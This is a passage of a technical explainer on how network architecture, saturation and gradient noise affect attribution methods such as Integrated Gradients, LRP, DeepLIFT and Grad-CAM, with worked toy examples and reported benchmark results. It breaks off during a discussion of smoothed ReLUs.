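# How network architecture and gradient behaviour affect the quality of explanations in deep neural networks

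## What attribution methods compute and how explanations are judged

A deep neural network turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into a prediction through a very long series of simple arithmetic steps, and nobody can read the reason for the prediction directly off those steps. Attribution methods partly address this by scoring how much each input feature (such as a pixel or a word) or internal component contributed to one chosen output. For images, the scores usually appear as a heatmap. These explanations are post hoc, meaning that they are computed after training, without changing the network. Engineers use them, among other things, to check whether an accurate network relies on sensible evidence or on some artifact in its data.

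Many attribution methods compute their scores from gradients, and a network's gradients depend on its design. Architecture therefore affects explanations as well as predictions.

### Layers, logits and gradients

A network is a chain of layers made of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the outputs ("activations") of the previous layer by learned weights, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer of a classifier produces one score per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Attribution methods usually explain the logit of a single class, written S below.

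The gradient of S consists of one partial derivative, ∂S/∂xᵢ, for each input xᵢ, which measures how fast the logit would change if that input changed by a tiny amount. Backpropagation computes all of these derivatives in one backward pass by applying the chain rule layer by layer from the logit to the input. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) expresses the gradient as a sum over all paths from an input to the logit. Each path contributes the product of the weights along it and the slopes of the nonlinear functions it crosses. A path through a ReLU that receives a negative sum contributes nothing, because the slope there is zero. The gradient therefore depends directly on the choice of activation function and on which layers connect to which.

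### The methods on a linear model

Ancona and colleagues use a toy model that is small enough to check by hand. It predicts total capital in ten years from two investments:

S = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂

Someone puts 100,000 dollars into the first investment and 1,000 into the second, so the model predicts 115,000.

The **plain gradient map** is just ∂S/∂xᵢ. Here it gives 1.05 and 10, whatever the amounts invested.

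**SmoothGrad** averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the input:

(1/n) Σₖ ∂S(x + εₖ)/∂xᵢ, where each εₖ is random Gaussian noise

In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) proposed averaging gradients over noisy copies of an image because plain gradient maps look speckled. Judging the maps by eye, they found that noise of 10–20% of the pixel range worked well and that more than 50 copies added little. In the linear model the gradient is the same everywhere, so the average is again 1.05 and 10.

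**Gradient×input** multiplies each derivative by the value of its input, xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ. It attributes 105,000 to the first investment and 10,000 to the second, which add up to the prediction.

**Integrated Gradients** (IG) comes from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. It needs a baseline x′, a reference input that stands for the absence of the features, such as a black image. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input, averages the gradient on the way, and multiplies by the distance travelled:

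IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In practice, IG approximates the integral with a sum over about 20 to 300 gradient computations. The attributions always add up to S(x) − S(x′), a property called completeness. With a baseline of zero dollars, the average slope in the toy model equals the slope, so IG also returns 105,000 and 10,000.

**Layer-wise relevance propagation** (LRP) works backwards from the value of the logit. Each neuron k hands its share of that value, its relevance Rₖ, down to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each one added to its sum:

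Rⱼ = Σₖ [aⱼwⱼₖ / (Σᵢ aᵢwᵢₖ + bₖ)] · Rₖ

Here a stands for activations, w for weights and b for the bias. The ε-rule variant adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero. In the toy model, the first investment supplied 105,000 of the 115,000, so it receives exactly that amount. In *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017) compare the procedure to electric current, which splits at each junction but keeps its total.

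LRP is a family of rules, and the best rule depends on the network. Some rules treat positive and negative contributions separately. Montavon and colleagues report that a rule that passes on some negative relevance worked well on the image classifier CaffeNet, while a rule restricted to positive contributions was more stable on the deeper GoogleNet.

**Grad-CAM** does not fit the toy model, because it needs a convolutional network, whose layers produce grids called feature maps. Each cell of a feature map records how strongly some learned pattern is present at one place in the image. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the feature maps Aᵏ of the last convolutional layer and give each one a weight, the average gradient of the logit over its Z cells:

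αₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂S/∂Aᵏ(u,v)

The heatmap is ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ), so it shows only evidence for the class. It has the same coarse resolution as the feature maps Aᵏ, which is 14 by 14 cells in VGG and AlexNet, and must be enlarged to cover the image.

### Sensitivity and contribution

The five methods that apply to the toy model give two different answers, which rank the investments in opposite orders. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad rank the second investment higher, while gradient×input, IG and LRP give the first more than ten times the attribution of the second. Both answers are valid because the gradient measures sensitivity, or how much difference one more dollar in each investment would make, while the other three methods measure how much each investment contributed to the 115,000.

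When the output is a heatmap, it is easy to confuse what would change a prediction with what supports it. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) warned that derivatives show what would make an image more or less like a car, not which parts of it are evidence for a car. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016) give an example in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*. For a photograph of a scooter, the sensitivity map highlights stretches of empty street. The street is not evidence for a scooter, but drawing motorbike-like shapes there would raise the score. The LRP map of the same prediction highlights only scooter-like structures.

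Terminology varies between papers. Ancona and colleagues call sensitivity "local" and contribution "global", while *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) uses "saliency" only for contribution. Other authors use "saliency map" for the plain gradient.

People usually want an explanation to show contribution, but contribution only makes sense relative to a baseline. Smilkov and colleagues give the example of a black ball on a white background. If black pixels have the value zero, gradient×input gives every pixel of the ball a score of zero, however much the network relies on the ball. IG with a black baseline also gives these pixels a score of zero, because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero for each of them.

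### Why the methods part on nonlinear models

In a linear model the slope is constant, so it does not matter where a method measures it. It does matter for a single ReLU neuron with a bias, such as S = ReLU(x − 1). At x = 2, the output and the slope are both 1, so gradient×input gives 2, twice the output. IG from zero uses the average slope along the path from 0 to 2. The slope is 0 on the first half and 1 on the second, so the average is ½ and the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1, as completeness requires. The ε-rule of LRP gives the input 2, like gradient×input, and assigns the remaining −1 to the bias. Ancona and colleagues proved that the ε-rule and gradient×input coincide in any network whose only nonlinear functions are ReLUs.

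With a zero baseline, gradient×input and IG differ only if the gradient changes between the baseline and the input. In a ReLU network with no biases, doubling the input doubles the output, and the gradient stays constant along the line from zero to the input. The two methods therefore agree even though the network is nonlinear, and Montavon and colleagues show that the gradient×input attributions sum exactly to the output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) is therefore too strict in listing gradient×input as complete only for linear models.

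When inputs interact, there may be no single correct attribution. Sarpong and Commey use the example S = x₁x₂ at (1, 1), where the output is 1. IG with a baseline of (0, 0) assigns ½ to each input, while gradient×input assigns 1 to each, for a total of 2. With a baseline of (1, 0), IG assigns all the credit to x₂, because only x₂ changes along the path.

A better attribution method would not resolve this either. Setting either x₁ or x₂ to zero lowers the output by 1, and so does setting both to zero, so no pair of scores can match all three effects. Ancona and colleagues proved more generally that the methods they studied predict the effect of removing every possible set of features only if the model behaves linearly, in which case the methods all agree. Real networks are far from linear. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which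 the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

### What makes an explanation good

Researchers have no list of correct attributions to compare explanations with, so they score them on several separate qualities. Quantus, a widely used software toolkit, sorts the metrics into six groups, which *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025) lists as faithfulness, robustness, localization, complexity, randomization and axiomatic metrics. Completeness is one axiomatic property. In randomization tests, researchers scramble the network's weights and check what happens to the explanation.

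*Faithfulness* is how well an attribution matches what the network uses. *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (2023) frames it as a requirement that more important features affect the model's decisions more strongly. Most tests remove features and measure how the output changes. One of them, infidelity, is the average squared difference between the change implied by the attribution and the actual change.

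*Localization* is the share of the attribution that falls on the image region known to contain the class. *How to Probe* (Gairola, Böhle and colleagues, 2025) divides the positive attribution inside the region by the total positive attribution. The region can be a hand-drawn box around the object. In the grid pointing game, the input is a grid of images from different classes, and the region is the cell that contains the class in question.

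*Robustness* is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. A common measure, max-sensitivity, is the largest change in the attribution within a small distance of the input. Montavon and colleagues show that gradient×input does badly on the function S = max(x₁, x₂). It attributes the whole output to x₁ at (3.01, 3) and to x₂ at (3, 3.01), although the output is the same at both points.

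*Simplicity* is the degree to which an explanation concentrates attribution on a few features. Papers call this measure "complexity" and usually compute it as the entropy of the attribution map, which is lower for simpler explanations, or the Gini index, which is higher.

These qualities can conflict badly. Suppose a boat detector relies mostly on water, with S = 1·boat + 9·water, and both features have the value 1 in a photograph. The logit is 10, and gradient×input assigns 1 to the boat and 9 to the water. These attributions are exactly right, but their localization score is only 10%. A second method that always assigns the whole logit to the boat scores 100%. Its map is very simple, barely changes when the photograph changes slightly, and satisfies completeness. But it implies that removing the boat would lower the logit by 10, when the true drop is 1, so its squared error is 81, compared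 with 0 for gradient×input.

Real networks do use context this way. Samek and colleagues compared the LRP relevance outside and inside the object's bounding box for the 20 classes of the PASCAL VOC 2007 image dataset. For "airplane" and "sheep", most of the relevance lay inside the box, while for "chair" and "sofa" the surroundings mattered much more. A low localization score on sofas could therefore mean that the explanation is poor, or that it correctly shows the network using the surroundings. The grid version is less affected because an object's usual surroundings stay in its own cell.

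Researchers have responded by reporting several metrics. *NObSP* (2026) does this, arguing that no single metric is neutral across families of attribution methods. This is sensible, but it does not settle what to conclude when the metrics disagree, as they often do. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Tomsett and colleagues in which the method ranked highest by one faithfulness metric was often ranked lowest by another.

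### Two meanings of "probe"

In research on explanations, "probe" refers to two kinds of small classifier, both trained on the activations of a network whose weights stay fixed.

A diagnostic probe measures what information a network's activations encode. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, gives the example of a network that labels the sentiment of a text. A researcher trains a second classifier, the probe, to predict parts of speech from the network's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations encode information about parts of speech. Its success does not show that the network uses this information to judge sentiment, which Belinkov considers a main limitation of probing.

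Many image networks now learn general features without class labels, so they have no logits for classes such as "sheep" or "sofa". To get these logits, a researcher freezes the backbone, which computes the features, and trains a small classifier on top, called a classification probe. The attribution method then explains the predictions of the backbone and probe together. This use of probes grew out of their use as diagnostics. *In-Context Probing* (2023), for instance, describes turning diagnostic probes on language models into working classifiers.

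### Equal predictions, unequal explanations

Two models can give identical predictions and still get very different explanations, and this problem motivates research on architecture and explanation. Gairola and colleagues demonstrated it with two linear classification probes on the same frozen backbone. They made the second probe by adding one fixed vector to the weights of every class in the first. This shifts all the logits of an image by the same amount, and softmax cancels the shift, so the two models give identical probabilities for every image. In the grid pointing game, LRP scored 65.7% with one probe and 11.9% with the other.

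The same attribution method can explain one network well and another badly, even when both predict equally well. The networks may rely on different evidence. For example, one may detect boats from the boats themselves and another from the surrounding water, in which case their maps should differ. Alternatively, the networks may use much the same evidence, but the layers between input and logit may distort the signal from which the method computes its scores. These two cases are hard to tell apart. Sundararajan and colleagues wrote that every empirical test they could think of failed to separate faults in the model from faults in the attribution method, or either of them from side effects of altering the input.

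## How saturation hides important inputs from the gradient

A network's output often stops rising once the input contains enough evidence for a class. The gradient can then be zero even for the inputs that raised the output. This effect, called saturation, is the best-known reason gradient-based explanations miss important inputs. Any function that levels off can cause it, including ReLU units and the softmax functions used in attention layers and to compute class probabilities.

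### Two small examples

Sundararajan and colleagues illustrated the problem with a function of one input:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so the plain gradient and gradient×input both give x an importance score of 0, even though setting x to 0 would take the output from 1 to 0. SmoothGrad helps only if its noise is large enough to push some of the noisy copies of the input below x = 1.

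IG from a baseline of 0 handles this case correctly. The slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second half, so the average slope is ½ and the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1, the full change in output. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (Walker, Jha and colleagues, 2023) repeats the example but incorrectly gives IG's attribution as 2.

With two inputs, a plateau can also defeat a simple deletion test. Take

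y = min(1, x₁ + x₂)

at (1, 1), which could stand for a car detector that needs to see only one of two wheels. Both gradients are 0. Deleting either input leaves the sum at 1, so the output does not change, but deleting both takes it to 0. On IG's path from (0, 0), each input has a gradient of 1 until the sum reaches 1 at the halfway point, and 0 from there on. Each input therefore gets ½.

### DeepLIFT

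Cases like the two wheels motivated DeepLIFT (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017), which compares every neuron's activation on the actual input with its activation on a reference input. *IG²* (Zhuo and Ge, 2024) describes DeepLIFT as replacing the gradient of each nonlinear function with an average gradient, which is the change in the function's output divided by the change in its input.

The wheel detector needs only one ReLU, because y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂). With (0, 0) as the reference, the calculation goes as follows:

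1. On the reference, the ReLU receives 1 and returns 1, so y = 0.
2. On the actual input, the ReLU receives −1 and returns 0, so y = 1.
3. The ReLU's input fell by 2 and its output fell by 1, so DeepLIFT uses a slope of ½ where the ordinary gradient is 0.
4. Each wheel lowered the ReLU's input by 1, which lowered its output by ½ and raised y by ½.

DeepLIFT gets the same answer as IG here, using a single backward pass. But it averages the slope of each function separately, so its result can depend on how someone writes the network. For x₂ ≥ 0, ReLU(x₁ − 1 − x₂) and ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − x₂) are always equal. At (3, 1), DeepLIFT gives the two inputs 1.5 and −0.5 for the shorter version and 2 and −1 for the longer one. IG gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both because it depends only on the function the network computes, a property called implementation invariance.

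### The saturated part of IG's path

IG works on these examples because the gradient on the plateau is exactly zero, so the steps there add nothing. Image classifiers have plateaus of another kind. The logit stays nearly constant along the path while the gradients of individual pixels remain large, because positive and negative contributions cancel. Adding two terms to the wheel detector reproduces this:

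S = min(1, x₁ + x₂) + 2x₁ − 2x₂

Along the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the added terms cancel, so S rises from 0 to 1 as before. But the gradients on the plateau are now 2 and −2, and IG adds them to its total.

Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, measured how much such steps matter in practice. For each image, they found α*, the first point on the path where the logit had completed 90% of its total change, and computed IG's integral separately on either side of it. LeftIG covers the path from the baseline to α* and RightIG covers the rest, so the two add up to ordinary IG. By completeness, LeftIG's attributions sum to 90% of the change in the logit and RightIG's to 10%.

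They ran this on 2,500 ImageNet validation images with three networks, a baseline of zero and 200 steps per path. To test faithfulness, they removed pixels in order of attribution, once starting from the highest and once from the lowest, and measured the area between the two output curves. An area of zero would mean the ranking carries no information.

| | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
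| Average α* | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| Size of RightIG relative to LeftIG | 2.48 | 1.77 | 1.73 |
| Cosine similarity, LeftIG and RightIG | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| Cosine similarity, LeftIG and full IG | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Cosine similarity, RightIG and full IG | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Faithfulness of LeftIG | 0.284 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Faithfulness of full IG | 0.249 | 0.146 | 0.128 |
| Faithfulness of RightIG | 0.157 | 0.088 | 0.081 |

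Most of the attribution comes from the saturated part of the path. In Inception-v3, the logit completes 90% of its rise in the first 28% of the path, but attributions from the remaining steps (RightIG) are two and a half times as large as those from the first steps (LeftIG), and the full map looks much more like RightIG. RightIG is still larger in Inception-v3 and ResNet-50 when the path is split at 99% of the change.

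LeftIG, which drops the saturated part of the path, improved faithfulness by 11–17% over full IG, a moderate gain. Its attributions also changed less than full IG's when Miglani and colleagues added small perturbations to the image. RightIG, which keeps only the saturated part, scored a little over half as well as LeftIG. That is still well above zero, so the saturated gradients carry some signal.

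### Weighting the steps

Later methods try to do better than cutting the path at a threshold. Each of them sacrifices something that IG guarantees. Besides completeness and implementation invariance, the relevant guarantees are:

- **Linearity:** if a model is the sum of two others, its attributions are the sums of theirs.
- **Symmetry:** if swapping two inputs never changes the output, and the two have equal values and equal baselines, they get equal attributions.
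- **Dummy:** an input that the model ignores gets zero.

**Integrated Decision Gradients**, the method of Walker and colleagues, multiplies the gradient at every step by the rate at which the output is changing along the path:

IDGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ (∂S/∂xᵢ) · (dS/dα) dα

Walker and colleagues take it as an axiom that gradients are irrelevant wherever the output is flat along the path. They also state that the method keeps completeness as long as the output never falls along the path, but the one-input example contradicts this. On the first half of the path, the gradient is 1 and the output rises at a rate of 2, so x gets an attribution of 2 × ½ × 1 × 2 = 2, although the output changed by only 1. In general, the attributions sum to the integral of (dS/dα)², which is larger for a logit that rises abruptly than for one that rises steadily to the same value. Linearity also fails, since doubling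 the logit quadruples the attributions.

These losses may not matter for ranking pixels. Walker and colleagues tested the rankings on 5,000 ImageNet images with three networks. Their insertion test adds pixels to a blurred image in order of attribution and records the class probability, so a higher score is better. Their deletion test removes pixels, so a lower score is better. With ResNet-101, Integrated Decision Gradients scored 0.592 on insertion and 0.108 on deletion, against 0.498 and 0.181 for IG and 0.535 and 0.148 for LeftIG. Integrated Decision Gradients came first in all twelve combinations of test and network.

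Some of this gain comes from better numerical integration. Walker and colleagues also concentrate the steps where the logit rises, and for one image they placed 31 of 50 steps in the first fifth of the path. In a separate comparison on ResNet-101, IG scored 0.513 on insertion. The new spacing alone raised this to 0.532, the new weights alone to 0.546, and both together to 0.586. Adding the spacing to the weights therefore helped about as much as the weights themselves had, although the spacing did little on its own.

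**Entropy-Regularized IG** comes from Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*. It takes the change in output at each step, ΔSₖ, and divides it among the inputs:

ERIGᵢ = Σₖ softmaxᵢ(g²/τ) · ΔSₖ

Here g² stands for the squared gradients at step k. Inputs with larger squared gradients get larger shares, and the temperature τ, usually 3, controls how unequal the shares are. A flat step has almost nothing to divide, so it has almost no effect. The method assumes that an input's squared gradient is a good measure of how much the input matters at that step.

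The shares at each step sum to one, so completeness still holds, but the dummy property fails because softmax never returns exactly zero. Suppose the wheel detector has a third input that it ignores. While the output rises, the gradients are 1, 1 and 0, and with τ = 3 the attributions are 0.37, 0.37 and 0.26, so the ignored input gets about a quarter of the credit. In an image, each ignored pixel gets a tiny share, but there may be so many of them that their combined share is large.

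Myana and colleagues report that Entropy-Regularized IG produces maps up to four orders of magnitude more stable than IG's under small perturbations. Most of that difference reflects the size of the attributions, which are very small when a method spreads the output thinly over all pixels. Two of the three stability metrics do not correct for size. On the one that does, Entropy-Regularized IG beat the next-best method by factors of 1.4 to 13, depending on the network. Even this result is ambiguous, because a map that gave every pixel the same share would be extremely stable but explain nothing.

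Its insertion and deletion scores were about the same as those of IDGI, an earlier method whose shares are proportional to the squared gradients. Localization improved more clearly. With ResNet-101, the overlap between the map and the object's outline was 0.16, compared with 0.08 for IG.

### Inputs that the straight path never tests

No weighting of the steps can help if an input's gradient is zero at every one of them. Zhuo and Ge give this example:

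y = max(x₁, x₂ − 1) at (3, 3)

The output is 3, and the straight path from a baseline of (0, 0) keeps x₁ and x₂ equal. The larger term is therefore always x₁, so the gradient is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂ along the whole path, and IG assigns all 3 units to x₁ and none to x₂. LeftIG and Integrated Decision Gradients also assign nothing to x₂.

Zhuo and Ge consider this result unreasonable. The case is less clear than they suggest, because deleting x₂ leaves the output at 3. But x₂ is a substantial backup, since it keeps the output at 2 if x₁ is deleted. A path that raises x₂ first and x₁ second gives x₂ 2 units and x₁ 1 unit, while the reverse order gives x₁ all 3. All these attributions satisfy completeness, and the choice of the straight path isn't based on any evidence that it suits the model.

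### Choosing another path

Guided IG, which Kapishnikov and colleagues proposed in 2021, builds its path step by step, each time changing the input features with the smallest current gradients. It therefore avoids steep regions for as long as possible. This approach assumes that large gradients along the path are mostly artifacts. Myana and colleagues object that it discards useful signal along with the noise. Any path from the baseline to the input preserves completeness, but a path that depends on the model breaks linearity.

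Independent results for Guided IG are mixed. In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared ten methods by insertion score minus deletion score, where higher is better. On ImageNet, Guided IG beat IG with all three of their networks, scoring 0.25 against 0.16 with ResNet18, for example. On a dataset of flowers, it lost to IG with VGG16, scoring 0.26 against 0.32. Myana and colleagues found that it had a worse deletion score than IG on all six of their ImageNet networks. It is also slow, taking about 20 times as long as IG per step, because each point on the path depends on the one before.

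**IG²**, the method of Zhuo and Ge, changes both the path and the baseline. It picks a reference image of another class, then repeatedly adjusts the pixels of the image being explained so that the activations in the network's second-to-last layer move towards those of the reference. The adjusted images form the path, and the last one is the baseline. In the example above, the method first lowers x₁ from 3 to 2, where the two terms are equal, and then lowers both inputs until the output reaches 0 at (0, 1). x₂ gets some of the credit because it affects the output on part of this path.

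IG² assumes that the pixels that matter are those that most quickly make the network's representation of an image resemble that of another class. It gives up linearity and a fixed baseline, so its attributions add up to the difference from an endpoint that the method constructs.

Zhuo and Ge report that on ImageNet their method scores 0.656 on insertion and 0.115 on deletion, compared with 0.476 and 0.205 for IG. In their results, Expected IG, which keeps the straight path but uses real images of another class as baselines, scores 0.557 and 0.116. The better baseline alone can therefore account for nearly all of the improvement in deletion and almost half of the improvement in insertion.

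The gains also did not appear on every dataset. Kim and colleagues, who chose the reference images at random, found that IG² did better than IG on ImageNet but far worse on the flowers, where it scored 0.02 with ResNet18, compared with 0.18 for IG.

**Spectral IG**, their own method, determines its path from the image alone. It treats the difference between the image and the baseline as a matrix and uses singular value decomposition to write that matrix as a sum of simple patterns ordered by strength. The path introduces the strongest patterns first, so broad shapes appear before fine texture. A setting controls how much the introduction of one pattern overlaps with the next, and at maximum overlap the path becomes IG's straight line.

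Because the path does not depend on the model, Spectral IG keeps completeness, linearity, the dummy property and implementation invariance. Kim and colleagues also prove a form of symmetry: if rotating or mirroring the whole image never changes the output, the attribution map rotates or mirrors with it. Symmetry between individual pixels can still fail, so two pixels with equal values that the model treats identically can get different attributions. This happens because their values can differ along the path. For example, in a 2 × 2 image with rows (2, 1) and (1, 1) and a black baseline, the top-right and bottom-right pixels both end at 1, but after the path has introduced only the strongest pattern, they are at 1.17 and 0.72.

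Spectral IG had the best combined score on ImageNet with all three networks (0.34 with ResNet18) and took only about 16% longer than IG. With ResNet18, however, a method that gradually sharpens a blurred image did better on the flower dataset and a dataset of pets. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that strong patterns are not necessarily the meaningful ones. In a small trial on text, their method approached IG's performance only when they set the overlap high, which makes the path nearly straight.

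### Adding curvature

When the gradient is zero, second derivatives might still reveal that an input matters. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, build on this idea for language models that predict one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. HETA scores each earlier token i as

Mᵢ · (β · Cᵢ + γ · Dᵢ)

Mᵢ measures how much attention flows from the token to the prediction. Cᵢ is the size of the second derivatives with respect to the token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token. Dᵢ measures how much the predicted probabilities change when the token is masked. The weights β and γ are both 0.5 by default.

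Second derivatives do little to correct for saturation, because on a plateau they are also zero or close to it. Pramanik and colleagues motivate HETA, which uses second derivatives, with ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2) at (0, 0), where the gradient and IG from a baseline of (−1, −1) are both zero. The second derivatives there are zero too. Smooth functions have nearly the same problem. For log(1 + eᶻ), another of their examples, the first and second derivatives at z = −10 are both about 0.00005.

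The masking term detects influence that derivatives miss, as long as removing a single token changes the prediction. When two tokens can substitute for each other, like the two wheels, masking only one of them doesn't change the prediction. The curvature is also zero, so HETA's formula gives both tokens a score of zero, while IG and DeepLIFT give each ½.

HETA also gives up completeness, and its scores are never negative, so it cannot show that a token counted against the prediction. On a test of long-range word associations with Llama-3.1 70B, HETA reportedly scored 9.9 on a perturbation-based faithfulness metric, compared with 1.55 for the next-best method and 0.13 for IG. Pramanik and colleagues also define an alignment score as the attribution on a relevant passage minus the attribution on a distracting one, after scaling the total to 1. This score cannot exceed 1, so the 4.8 they report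 for HETA on GPT-J is hard to accept.

### Are the saturated gradients noise?

Most of these repairs produce cleaner maps, but they can do so by removing real contributions that cancel along one particular path. The extended wheel detector, S = min(1, x₁ + x₂) + 2x₁ − 2x₂, is an example. At (1, 1), deleting x₁ lowers the output by 2, and deleting x₂ raises it by 2. In the table below, the path is cut at the halfway point, where the output stops changing.

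| | x₁ | x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in output when deleted | 2 | −2 | |
| IG | 2.5 | −1.5 | 1 |
| LeftIG | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| RightIG | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Integrated Decision Gradients | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Entropy-Regularized IG (τ = 3) | 0.94 | 0.06 | 1 |

The strong opposition from x₂ reflects how the model behaves, and much of the evidence for it lies on the plateau. LeftIG shrinks this opposition to a third of IG's value. Entropy-Regularized IG turns it into slight support, because the method gives every input a positive share whenever the output rises.

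Real networks seem to contain both noise and behaviour of this kind. The lower faithfulness and stability of RightIG suggest that saturated gradients are noisier than the rest, but an experiment by Myana and colleagues suggests that noise is not the whole explanation. They made a variant of their method that restores the sign of each gradient, so that pixels whose gradients keep changing sign along the path cancel out. With ResNet-101, the overlap with the object rose from 0.16 to 0.25, but the deletion score worsened from 0.33 to 0.70. They attribute this to the cancelled pixels, which they say lie mostly in the background but still affect the network's response when removed. The variant's maps matched the objects better partly because they left out pixels the network was using.

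The plateau usually covers the part of the path closest to the photograph, while most of the logit's increase often happens on much fainter versions of it. For one image, Walker and colleagues judged that the gradients at 2% of the path already gave an excellent explanation. Those gradients show how the network reacts to a barely visible picture, which may differ from how it reacts to the photograph.

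Discounting the plateau therefore shifts the map's emphasis from the features that matter around the finished image to those that first raise the logit above the baseline. Miglani and colleagues recommend plotting the output and the size of the gradients along the path, and comparing LeftIG with full IG when the saturated part is large. If the two maps differ, deleting the pixels where they differ, individually and in groups, can help show whether the network uses them.

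## How depth, ReLU units and downsampling make gradients noisy

Saturation makes the gradient too small. A gradient can also be large but erratic, as in this function of one input:

f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x)

The output always stays within 0.01 of x, but the slope is 1 + 10 cos(1000x), which ranges from −9 to 11. The slope is 6.6 at x = 1 and −5.7 at x = 1.003. A network that computed this function instead of f(x) = x would make almost identical predictions, but its gradient and gradient×input would both be useless for judging how much x matters. IG from a baseline of 0 would work, because with a single input, completeness means that the attribution equals the output.

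Ordinary training does little to prevent such wiggles because it rewards correct outputs without constraining slopes. Smilkov and colleagues found them in a trained Inception-v3 classifier. They changed a photograph in small steps into a slightly noisy copy that looks the same to a person, and tracked the derivatives for one pixel. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the derivatives swung widely, even relative to the largest derivative in the image. When this happens at thousands of pixels, the gradient map looks speckled.

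### Depth and shattered gradients

In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) compared the gradients at different inputs in networks with random weights. Their simplest network takes one number as input, outputs one number, and has 200 ReLU neurons per hidden layer. They computed its slope at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, neighbouring inputs have similar slopes, because each active neuron adds a fixed amount to the slope and a small step switches only a few neurons on or off. With 24 layers, the slopes look like white noise, so knowing the slope at one input barely helps predict the slope at the next.

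Treating the gradient as a sum over the paths on which every neuron is active shows how quickly the similarity between gradients disappears with depth. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that each input activates half the neurons in every layer, and that a quarter are active for both inputs in any pair. Half of the neurons that are active for one input are therefore also active for the other, so after L layers the two inputs share (½)ᴸ of their active paths. Because different paths have uncorrelated weights, the correlation between the two gradients is also (½)ᴸ, or about 0.001 after ten layers.

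Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, slow this decay. The copied signal contributes equally to the gradients at both inputs. Each layer multiplies the variance of the gradient by 1 + 1 = 2 and the covariance by 1 + ½ = 3/2, so the correlation still decays exponentially, but by a factor of ¾ per layer instead of ½.

The large improvement comes from combining skip connections with batch normalization, which rescales each neuron's values using their mean and variance over a batch of examples. In a network with skip connections, the signal grows with depth, so batch normalization shrinks what each later layer adds relative to the input that the skip connection copies. Designers can shrink this addition further by multiplying it by a constant s.

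| Network | Correlation after L layers | At 100 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | (1/2)ᴸ | about 0 |
| Skip connections only | (3/4)ᴸ | about 0 |
| Skip connections and batch normalization, s = 1 | roughly 1/√L | 0.1 |
| Skip connections and batch normalization, s = 0.1 | roughly 10/√L | 0.7 |

Balduzzi and colleagues saw the same contrast in convolutional networks given photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. Groups of images with similar gradients were still visible in a 50-layer network with skip connections, but not in a plain network of the same depth.

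These results have two limits. The assumption about shared neurons fits unrelated images better than nearly identical ones, which activate mostly the same neurons. More importantly, the analysis applies only to networks at initialization. Balduzzi and colleagues expected shattering to lessen as a network learns, and called its effect on training an open problem. Sarpong and Commey describe shattering as a known property of deep networks and a stronger failure than saturation, but the proof supports this only for untrained networks. Separate evidence is needed to show whether trained networks behave the same way and whether depth lowers the quality of their attributions.

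### ReLU kinks and expected frequency

The slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, so a ReLU network divides the space of possible images into many regions. The gradient is constant within each region and jumps at the boundaries. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these jumps make the gradient maps of trained networks grainy.

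They measure graininess by expected frequency. A Fourier transform writes a map as a sum of wave patterns, from broad to fine. If S(ω) is the share of the map's power at frequency ω, then

EF = ∫ ω S(ω) dω

which is the average frequency in the map. On a row of four pixels, the map (1, 1, −1, −1) completes one cycle, so its expected frequency is 1. The map (1, −1, 1, −1) completes two cycles and has an expected frequency of 2. Before the calculation, Mehrpanah and colleagues replace the gradient values with their ranks, so that a few extreme pixels do not dominate.

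To vary the sharpness of the kink, they smooth the ReLU with a Gaussian. This amounts to averaging the ReLU over random shifts of its input z. For standard normal shifts, *Playing the network backward* (2026) gives the result as zΦ(z) + φ(z), where φ is the normal density and Φ its cumulative distribution. In practice, Mehrpanah and colleagues use a close approximation called softplus:

softplus(z) = (1/β) ln(1 + e^(βz))

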